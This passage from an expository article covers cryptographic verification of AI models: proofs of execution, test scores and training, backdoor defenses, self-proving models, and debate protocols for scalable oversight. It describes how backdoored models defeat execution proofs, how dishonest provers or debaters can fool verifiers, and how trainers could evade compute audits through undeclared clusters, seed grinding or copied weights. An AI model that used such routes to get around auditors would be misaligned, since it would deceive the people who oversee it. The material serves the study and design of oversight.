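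A proof of execution does not protect against either backdoor. When an applicant submits a doctored application, the committed weights do produce an approval, so the proof is valid. A proof of training would expose the second backdoor only if it also covered where the random numbers came from.

Some defenses work without finding the backdoor. The bank could add random noise to each application before classifying it, which destroys the hidden signal if the noise is larger than the applicant's changes. But a company that expects this defense can design a backdoor that needs larger changes. In 2025 Goldwasser, Jonathan Shafer, Neekon Vafa and Vinod Vaikuntanathan published methods for tasks whose correct answers have a known structure, which excludes medical advice. If the correct answers follow a linear rule f, for example, the client can pick a random r, ask the model about x + r and r, and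 subtract the second answer from the first, because f(x + r) − f(r) = f(x). Each question looks random on its own, so it almost never contains the trigger.

Backdoors that an attacker plants only by adding bad examples to the training data are probably easier to find. Goldwasser and colleagues expect existing statistical tests to detect them, and *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (2026) makes the same distinction in its title.

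### Proving that a checker accepted the answer

One way to guarantee that the answer y to a question x is correct is to prove instead that the prover knows a certificate z such that the checker accepts x, y and z. This statement doesn't mention the model or its weights, so if the checker is correct, the answer is correct regardless of what produced it.

Proving that an output passes a check can also take much less computing time. Suppose an AI system finds a satisfying assignment for a formula with a million clauses, and checking the assignment takes ten million processor cycles. At the speed OpenVM reached in January 2026, proving those cycles would take about one second of graphics-card time plus some fixed overhead. A single unbatched FlashProve proof takes 58 seconds and does not show whether the assignment satisfies the formula.

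A client who has the certificate and enough time can run the checker without any proof. The proof is useful if the certificate is very large or must stay secret. For example, a security company's AI system might find an input that crashes a bank's software. The checker would be a program that runs the software on a given input and reports whether it crashes. Before agreeing on a price with the bank, the company could use a zero-knowledge proof to convince it that such an input exists without revealing the input.

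### Models trained to prove their answers

*Models That Prove Their Own Correctness* (Amit, Goldwasser and colleagues, 2024) describes how to train a model to produce evidence that its own answers are correct. In its opening example, a student asks a language model an algebra question and gets the answer 42. Even if the model scores 90 percent on algebra tests, the student doesn't know whether this answer is right.

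These definitions separate average performance from a guarantee for each answer. Let F*(x) be the one correct answer to question x, and let μ be a probability distribution over questions. A model is α-correct if it gives F*(x) with probability at least α when x is drawn from μ. The verifier is a fixed program that people write for the task, and s is its soundness error.

A model is β-self-proving if, given a question drawn at random from a distribution μ, it answers and convinces the verifier that the answer is correct with probability at least β. The model may fail on some questions, but the verifier accepts a wrong answer from any model, however it was trained, with probability at most s. A β-self-proving model therefore answers correctly with probability at least β − s on questions drawn from μ.

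Amit and colleagues tested this on greatest common divisors. For 212 and 159, the answer is 53. The proof consists of two integers, 1 and −1, and the verifier checks two things:

- 1 × 212 + (−1) × 159 = 53
- 53 divides both 212 and 159

Any sum of this form is a multiple of the greatest common divisor, and no common divisor is larger than it. A number that passes both checks must therefore be the greatest common divisor, so the soundness error is zero.

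They trained small transformers with 6.3 million weights on pairs of numbers up to 10,000 and tested them on 1,000 new pairs.

| Training | Correct answers | Correct answers with a valid proof |
| --- | --- | --- |
| answers only | 99.8% | – |
| answers and proofs | 98.8% | 60.3% |
| answers and proofs, then reinforcement learning | 98.9% | 78.3% |
| answers, proofs and intermediate steps | 98.6% | 96.0% |

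For the reinforcement learning, the model attempted proofs and learned only from those the verifier accepted. This doesn't require examples of good proofs, but the model must already succeed some of the time. The run took more than a month on one graphics card, while training with intermediate steps took about 75 minutes. In that version, the model first writes some steps of Euclid's algorithm, the standard way to find the two integers, and the verifier sees only the final two integers. The models also proved answers for some inputs that need more steps than their training examples showed, so they weren't just copying out the algorithm.

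A rejected proof is much weaker evidence than an accepted one. The model in the second row failed to prove about 40 percent of its answers, but only about 3 percent of those unproved answers were wrong. For the model in the last row, about a third of the unproved answers were wrong.

Training a model on proofs requires example proofs, which are hard to find for some tasks. Amit and colleagues suggest generating them backward, for instance by choosing factors first and multiplying them to get the number to be factored. They warn that the model may then learn patterns in how the problems were made instead of how to solve them. They also prove that if the model satisfies certain mathematical conditions, training succeeds with a number of examples that grows with the square of the proof's length. Real neural networks don't generally satisfy one of these conditions, concavity.

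Each of these models handles one task. Amit and colleagues leave to future work a general model that can satisfy many verifiers. They regard reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, now a widespread way to train language models, as an implementation of their method. Someone must still write a verifier that recognizes correct answers, which takes a few lines of code for a greatest common divisor but which nobody knows how to do for good legal advice.

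### Judgments and facts outside the computer

Suppose the task is to decide whether a contract is fair, and "fair" means an expert would approve of it. One could describe the review as a program that sometimes asks the expert a question and continues with the answer. Theorists call such an outside source an oracle. The program can use the oracle's answers but has no access to how the oracle produces them.

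Sum-check doesn't work for expert judgments about whether clauses are acceptable, because it needs a computation written as additions and multiplications, which the verifier can evaluate at a random point. An expert can judge only actual clauses, and a random point usually doesn't correspond to one.

No other method can solve the problem in general, as this example shows. An oracle holds the answers to a million yes-or-no questions, and the prover claims that the number of "yes" answers is even. The verifier has time to ask the oracle only a thousand of the questions. Suppose the number is odd. A cheating prover can pick one question at random and behave exactly as an honest prover would if that question had the opposite answer. The claim would then be true, so the verifier would have to accept it. The verifier can detect the cheating only if it asks the oracle that one question, and the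 chance of that is about one in a thousand. More rounds or cleverer challenges don't help, because the cheater can answer all of them consistently.

*The Random Oracle Hypothesis is False* (Chang, Chor and colleagues, 1992) uses this argument to prove that IP = PSPACE fails for almost all oracles. If the prover and verifier can consult the same random oracle, some problems solvable with polynomial memory have no interactive proof, even with several cooperating provers. *Separations with Immunity Relative to a Random Oracle in Computational Complexity* (2026) strengthens the result with a problem for which an interactive proof can cover at most finitely many of the "yes" cases.

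*On the Impossibility of Probabilistic Proofs in Relativized Worlds* (Chiesa and Liu, 2020) extends the impossibility to PCPs, which are long proof strings that a verifier reads in only a few places. A relativized computation has access to an oracle. For some t-step computations with a random oracle, no PCP verifier can run in time that grows more slowly than t.

Cryptography doesn't help either. *Relativized Succinct Arguments in the ROM Do Not Exist* (Barbara, Chiesa and Guan, 2024) proves that even if cheating provers have limited computing power, the verifier may have to make about as many queries as the original computation did.

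These theorems are about oracles without any structure. Barbara and colleagues point out that succinct arguments do exist for some other oracles, including one that signs its answers. In practice, a database could sign its answers. The prover would collect them and prove that all the signatures are valid and that the program gives the claimed result with these answers. The proof would show what the database contained, but not whether its contents are true. Human experts would first have to answer every question and sign their answers, so the method would save computing time but no human work.

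### Debate between two provers

In the example with a million questions, the verifier fails because it can't identify which answer is false. A second prover assigned to refute the first could point it out. In 2018, Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed having two AI systems argue against each other in front of a human judge. In their version, the honest debater may need unlimited computation. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) removed this requirement.

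Their simplest protocol has three steps:

1. Prover A writes out the whole computation, including the answer to every question it would put to a human.
2. Prover B names one step that it says is wrong.
3. The verifier checks only that step, asking a human if the step is a judgment. A wins if the step is right, and otherwise B wins.

For a computation of T steps, an honest prover needs time on the order of T log T. The number of questions for humans stays constant however long the computation is. The protocol resembles refereed delegation between competing providers, except that the disputed step can be a human judgment. The protocol assumes that the verifier can read selected parts of A's text and that the provers can question separate copies of each other. Without these assumptions, the provers must narrow the dispute to one step by repeated halving, as in refereed delegation, and the verifier's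 work grows with the memory the computation uses.

People don't always agree, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues also model human judgments as random. In their example, a researcher wants a review of studies on whether caffeine helps college students learn. Prover A excludes one study and states that a human rater would find a clear flaw in it with probability 3/4. If prover B objects, the verifier asks many raters, and A wins if the share who see the flaw is close enough to 3/4.

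The number of raters can be very large even though it is constant. It depends on K, which measures how sensitive the final result is to individual judgments. If every probability changes by at most one percentage point, the probability of the final result changes by at most K points. With K = 1, the published protocol takes about 20 million answers to the disputed question, because it has to estimate a probability to within 1/600. A tighter analysis could reduce this, but that precision would still require several hundred thousand answers under ordinary statistics. The number also grows with K², and K can be as large as the number of steps. The theorem shows how the human work grows, but it doesn't show that such a debate is practical.

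Brown-Cohen and colleagues intend the protocol mainly for training. The two models learn by competing, and human raters settle some disputes. After training, no human takes part, and the user trusts A's output unless B objects.

The guarantee assumes that one of the two provers is honest and can find the other's mistakes. That prover must also predict human judgments accurately, because it can't ask a person about every step. The argument must be one that people could check completely given enough time. Human judgment must also be right, since the protocol at best reproduces the verdict people would reach after reviewing everything.

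### Later work on debate

Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open what happens if a complete argument is too long to write down. In that case, the debaters break a claim into smaller claims, and a dishonest debater can build an argument whose flaw is extremely hard to find. The opponent may know that the conclusion is false but be unable to say which step is wrong. Researchers call this the obfuscated arguments problem.

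In 2025 the same three researchers proposed prover-estimator debate as a response. One model breaks the claim into parts, and the other estimates how likely each part is to be true, without having to find the false one. The first model then challenges one of the estimates. The method needs a stability assumption, roughly that small errors in the estimates don't change the conclusion. *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) studies how much of a debate the judge has to inspect.

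*How to Avoid Debate* questions whether two models will have equal abilities and whether one of them will be truthful. It returns to a single prover and avoids the impossibility theorems by restricting the computation or the oracle. If the computation is restricted, it must be robust, meaning its result stays the same if a small share of the oracle's answers are wrong. The prover commits to all the questions and answers, then proves that the computation gives the claimed result with these answers. The verifier opens a few random positions and asks the oracle those questions itself.

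Suppose the prover claims that experts would approve most of 10,000 proposals, when they would approve only 4,000. To reach a majority, the prover has to falsify more than 1,000 answers, or a tenth of the total. The chance that 100 random checks miss all of them is less than 1 in 37,000.

In the second case, the oracle is a low-degree polynomial, so the verifier only needs to query it at one random point, for the same reason as in sum-check. A database can be extended to such a polynomial, but someone the verifier trusts has to evaluate the extension. There is no known way to express human judgment as a low-degree polynomial.

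*How to Avoid Debate* argues that robustness is a natural requirement because people make mistakes anyway. However, it uses the same motivating example as Brown-Cohen and colleagues, a long legal contract in which every passage has to be right. That task isn't robust. If one of 10,000 clauses is bad, the prover has to falsify only one answer, and the verifier would need to check half the clauses for an even chance of finding it. Asking five experts about each clause doesn't help, since the false answers are still only 5 out of 50,000. In a debate, an honest opponent that knows which clause is bad can point to it directly.

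## Proofs about accuracy and training

A proof of execution covers one reply from one committed model. The same protocols can prove claims about a model as a whole, such as that it scores 90 percent on a test or that it learned only from a declared dataset. Someone first has to express the claim as a fixed computation. The proof guarantees only the result of that computation, so its value depends on how well the computation captures the property people care about.

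### Proving a test score

In South and colleagues' 2024 method, a developer commits to secret weights, runs the model on a public dataset, and proves that the outputs give the stated accuracy or fairness score. Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang report in *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* that the largest model South and colleagues tested had about 250,000 weights. *A Survey of Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Machine Learning* calls this task verifiable testing and defines the claim as a score that follows from a declared dataset, a committed model and a specified evaluation protocol.

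Model size is no longer the main obstacle. At about 0.8 cents per batched FlashProve proof, proving the answers to 1,000 short test questions would cost about $8. An evaluator who sees the answers can count the correct ones without further proof. Proving the count too is useful when the answers have to stay secret.

What an accuracy score means depends on who chose the questions and when. Suppose a developer proves that a model answered 900 of 1,000 questions correctly. If the developer knew the questions beforehand, it could have trained the model on the answers. The proof would still be valid, but the score would not be evidence of how well the model answers other questions.

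Now suppose the developer commits to the weights, and an auditor then draws the questions at random from a large secret pool. The weights can't depend on which questions are drawn, so the auditor can compute a standard confidence interval. With 95 percent confidence, the model's accuracy on the whole pool is between about 88 and 92 percent, however the developer trained it.

The developer could still inflate its score by trying repeatedly, so the auditor has to count the attempts. If the developer submits 20 equally good versions of the model, each tested on a fresh draw of questions, the best score will on average be almost two points too high.

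### Committing before the auditor picks the test

Liang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *zkLLMPoT*, build this order into a protocol for language models:

1. The auditor fixes a measure and a range of acceptable values.
2. The trainer turns the architecture and the measure into a circuit and commits to the weights.
3. The auditor picks the test texts and sends them to the trainer.
4. The trainer runs the model on the texts and proves that the committed weights give the value v.
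5. The auditor checks the proof and accepts if v lies in the range.

"PoT" stands for proof of training, but the proof covers only one pass of the finished model over the test texts. The statement being proved doesn't include the calculations that produced the weights, so the proof takes the same amount of computation whether training took ten steps or ten million.

For texts of 512 tokens, the reported proving time on an A100 is 41 to 59 seconds for models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion weights and 131 seconds for 13 billion. Checking a proof takes less than half a second. Committing to 13 billion weights takes about half an hour, but the trainer does this only once per model. The largest model has 104 times as many weights as the smallest, but its proving time is only 8.3 times as long. Softmax takes more than half of the proving time for the models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion weights, and the time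 it takes depends on the length of the text and the number of attention scores.

These times are sums of separate measurements, not timings of complete proofs. Liang and colleagues timed individual operations on synthetic numbers, using the dimensions of real models, and estimated some of the times for the non-linear functions by interpolation. A complete proof could take longer.

The usual measure is the loss, which is lower when the model gives more probability to the tokens that actually come next. In published results that Liang and colleagues cite, extra training on biomedical text lowered the average loss on such text from 1.32 to 0.99, so the typical probability of the correct token rose from about 27 to 37 percent. The same kind of training raised the loss on the original text from 1.19 to 1.63, so the typical probability there fell from about 30 to 20 percent. An auditor who tested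 only biomedical text would certify the improvement without detecting that the model had become worse on the original text.

The proof also leaves open where the weights came from. A trainer who copied someone else's model could pass the audit without training anything.

### Proving the training steps

A proof about a model's origin has to cover its training. A training step runs the model on a batch of examples, works backward through the layers to compute gradients, which measure how each weight affects the loss, and then changes the weights slightly. The gradients of a matrix product are also matrix products, so sum-check works for both the forward and backward passes. Lookup tables can cover the derivatives of the non-linear functions.

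Proving training takes less computation with low-rank adaptation because most weights stay fixed. For a 4,096-by-4,096 weight matrix, the trainer might adjust only two thin matrices of width 8. Together they have about 65,500 entries, compared with 16.8 million in the full matrix.

*VeriLoRA* (Liao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proves such steps for models with up to 13 billion weights. The proof shows that the forward pass, the backward pass and the update followed the declared rules, without revealing the weights or the training data.

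Xia and colleagues measured 253 seconds to prove one training step for a model with 7 billion weights and 2,048 tokens, and 40 seconds to check the proof. At that rate, a run of 1,000 steps would take about 70 hours to prove and 11 hours to check. If proving takes about 1,000 times as long as training, as VeriLoRA reports, the training itself would take only about four minutes. A client with a suitable graphics card and access to the weights and data could check the run faster by repeating it, so these proofs make sense mainly when the weights or data have to stay secret.

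A proof of one training step also doesn't show what happened in the others. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (Akgül, Borg and colleagues, 2025) therefore covers all the training from a public starting model to the released one. The trainer commits to the data sources and their licenses, the preprocessing, and quotas that limit how much of each kind of data the training may use. The proofs show that the batches came from the committed data and that the training kept to the quotas. Recursion then combines the proofs of all steps into one certificate.

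Proving reportedly takes 16.8 to 31.2 seconds per step of 2,048 tokens on two to four graphics cards. The final certificate is 4 to 6 megabytes, and a client can check it in less than 0.2 seconds. The fixed-point arithmetic raised perplexity by 2 to 3 percent. Xia and colleagues found no model size in the paper, so the speed is hard to compare with VeriLoRA's.

The list of sources can still be false. If the trainer labels a pirated book as licensed, the proof shows only that the model learned from a file with that label. The public starting model may also have learned from the book. *Verifiable Data Provenance in Machine Learning Training* describes a bank that suspects another company of training on stolen customer records. A proof that the company trained correctly doesn't show whether its dataset overlaps with the bank's, and the bank may break privacy law if it discloses its records to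 find out.

### Proving that training protected privacy

Differential privacy limits how much any one person's data can influence the trained model. Suppose two datasets differ in one person's data, and training produces a model in some set S with probability p on the first dataset and q on the second. Training is (ε, δ)-differentially private if p ≤ e^ε · q + δ for every such pair of datasets and every set S. This is a property of the random training procedure, so nobody can confirm it from the finished weights, because a procedure without any protection might have produced the same ones.

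The standard method computes a separate gradient for each example and shortens any gradient longer than a limit C to length C. With C = 5, the gradient (6, 8), which has length 10, becomes (3, 4). The trainer then averages the gradients and adds random Gaussian noise. A dishonest trainer could skip the noise to get a more accurate model.

*VeriDP* (Abdolmaleki, Asadi and colleagues, 2026) proves every part of this procedure. For each batch, the proof shows that the examples belong to a committed dataset, that the trainer computed and shortened their gradients correctly, and that the noise came from a committed random seed. Recursion keeps the final proof at about 4 kilobytes, and checking it takes 5 milliseconds or less.

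On one processor core, VeriDP took 53 seconds to prove 20 training batches for a network with about 100,000 weights and 86 minutes for one with 11.2 million. An earlier system, *Confidential-DPproof*, needed about 100 hours for a model with 41,000 weights, and its auditor had to stay online throughout. The certified privacy guarantee in VeriDP's experiments was ε = 2.92, which means that, ignoring δ, one person's data could still make some outcomes up to 19 times as likely.

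The trainer could cheat through the seed. The trainer picks a secret number k and commits to it, and the program combines k with a hash of the commitment and details such as the dataset and the batch number. Before publishing the commitment, the trainer could privately train with thousands of values of k and keep the one whose noise reduced accuracy the least. Abdolmaleki and colleagues argue that their design prevents this, but they also recommend adding public randomness, which would prevent it if the public random value appears only after the commitment.

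The privacy argument also has a mathematical gap. Abdolmaleki and colleagues argue that the circuit's noise is close to a true Gaussian in total variation distance, which is the largest difference in the probability that two distributions give to any event. But the circuit produces noise with a fixed number of digits, so the noise takes one of finitely many values. A true Gaussian has probability zero of taking any of those values, so the distance is 1, the largest possible. The noise may still protect privacy, but this needs a separate proof for rounded noise. Without one, an auditor who accepts the SNARK can conclude that the trainer followed the formula but not that the formula gives the stated ε.

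Privacy proofs don't always have to follow every training step. *Efficient Public Verification of Private ML via Regularization* (2025) divides training into phases and uses a zero-knowledge proof to show, for each phase, that the gradient of the objective at the final weights is below a set limit. As with zkLLMPoT, the check doesn't depend on how many steps the trainer took. It is most informative for objectives with a single minimum, where a small gradient can guarantee that the weights are close to that minimum. Large neural networks generally don't have such objectives.

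### A proposal for frontier training

Governments may want proofs about the training of the largest models, for example to enforce a limit on computing power. Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang proposed a design for this in June 2026. It would work as follows:

- Before training, the trainer commits to the training procedure, the dataset and the initial weights.
- During training, the graphics cards hash six tables of intermediate values per layer at every step. A separate device hashes the traffic between machines, so that the trainer can't invent records of a run that never happened.
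- The auditor picks random steps and random entries in their tables. The trainer repeats those steps, and a zkVM proves that the selected values match the commitments and follow from the committed inputs.

The zkVM would have special equations for the floating-point formats used in training, so the proof would cover the real calculation instead of an integer version. Each step's proof could also update a running total of the computation used and show that the total is below a declared limit.

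For a model like Llama 3.1, with 405 billion weights and a training budget of $100 million, Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that the trainer's extra cost would be 2 to 10 percent. Most of this comes from making every calculation exactly repeatable, which slowed a 7-billion-weight model on eight H100s by 1.6 to 8.2 percent. Hashing adds 1.6 to 3.3 percent with current software and would add 0.5 to 1.5 percent with optimized software. These figures assume one way of dividing the model among graphics cards. In another common arrangement, the settings that make communication repeatable reduce its speed by 64 to 89 percent.

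The proofs themselves add a further cost. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues expect it to be a fraction of a percent of the training budget, but they haven't built the system. The table shows what existing systems need to prove training steps. Most of the figures come from the systems' developers, but Liang and colleagues collected the figures for two older systems, ZKAudit and Kaizen. The hardware differs, so the times are only roughly comparable.

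| System | Model | Proving time per step |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ZKAudit | image recognition, 3.5 million weights | 328 s |
| Kaizen | image recognition, 10.1 million weights | 882 s |
| VeriDP | image recognition, 11.2 million weights | 258 s |
| VeriLoRA | language models, 3 to 13 billion weights, mostly fixed | 122–249 s |
| Verifiable Fine-Tuning | language model of unstated size, mostly fixed | 16.8–31.2 s |

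The proposal's single-digit target depends on proving very few steps, not on making proofs thousands of times more efficient. Suppose a full proof of a step takes 1,000 times as much computation as the step itself. To keep the added computation at 1 percent, the auditor could request proofs of only ten steps in a run of a million. If the trainer cheated in 1 percent of all steps, ten random checks would miss the cheating about 90 percent of the time.

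The design reduces computation further by checking only some entries in each table. An auditor who checks 4,605 random entries would almost certainly find an error if at least 1 percent of the table were wrong. But the auditor would miss a single wrong entry in a table of a million more than 99 percent of the time. A SNARK for the whole step would catch it, but would require much more computation.

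Even the sampled checks are large. Each multiplication and its addition together need about 90 constraints, so checking 4,605 entries of one matrix product with rows of 16,384 numbers takes about 6.8 billion constraints. That is more than ten times what DeStefano and colleagues consider reasonable for most single machines, so the work would have to be split into pieces.

The closest measured result comes from a fine-tuning system that Xia and colleagues cite. It commits to intermediate values during training and later reruns randomly selected blocks inside trusted hardware. The overhead was 11 to 36 percent, and for a 14-billion-weight model the system had to store 179 to 304 gigabytes for every 2,048 examples. The 2 to 10 percent target therefore looks ambitious but not absurd for recording, though it is much less certain for proving.

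Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues expect a working prototype within about 36 months and list 13 open problems. They consider the riskiest to be a zero-knowledge proof of the backward pass for at least a million weights, and write that nobody has demonstrated one. Kaizen and VeriDP have done this for models with more than ten million weights, but only in fixed-point arithmetic, and the floating-point version that the proposal needs is still missing. The design also doesn't yet cover mixture-of-experts models or reinforcement learning, both important for current frontier models.

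A finished system would still prove only that a declared run stayed within its limit. The trainer could use a second, undeclared cluster, and could also start the declared run from weights already trained there, unless the rules required the initial weights to come from a public random seed.

### Choosing the computation to prove

For some properties, people disagree about which computation to prove. zkLLMPoT can express fairness as the difference between a model's average losses on texts about two groups. Suppose a model for loan decisions makes ten mistakes per hundred applicants in each group. A fairness test based on error rates would show no difference, but if all the mistakes in one group are wrongful rejections and all those in the other are wrongful approvals, most people would call the model unfair. A proof can guarantee that the developer calculated the chosen measure correctly,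 but not that the measure was the right one.

Choosing a better measure can help more than improving the proof system. A customer might ask for proof that a provider ran a very large model, believing that larger models give better answers. Xia and colleagues point out that the provider could choose weights that make the large model do only the calculation of a much smaller one, and the proof would still be valid. A score on questions that an auditor picked after the commitment would be closer to what the customer wants to know.

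Proofs about the same weights can also support each other. One could show how a developer trained the weights, another how they scored on an audit, and a third that they produced a particular reply. In practice, the proof systems use different commitment schemes and different quantized versions of a model, so the developer would need further proofs that the commitments contain the same weights, or that one version is a correctly rounded copy of another.
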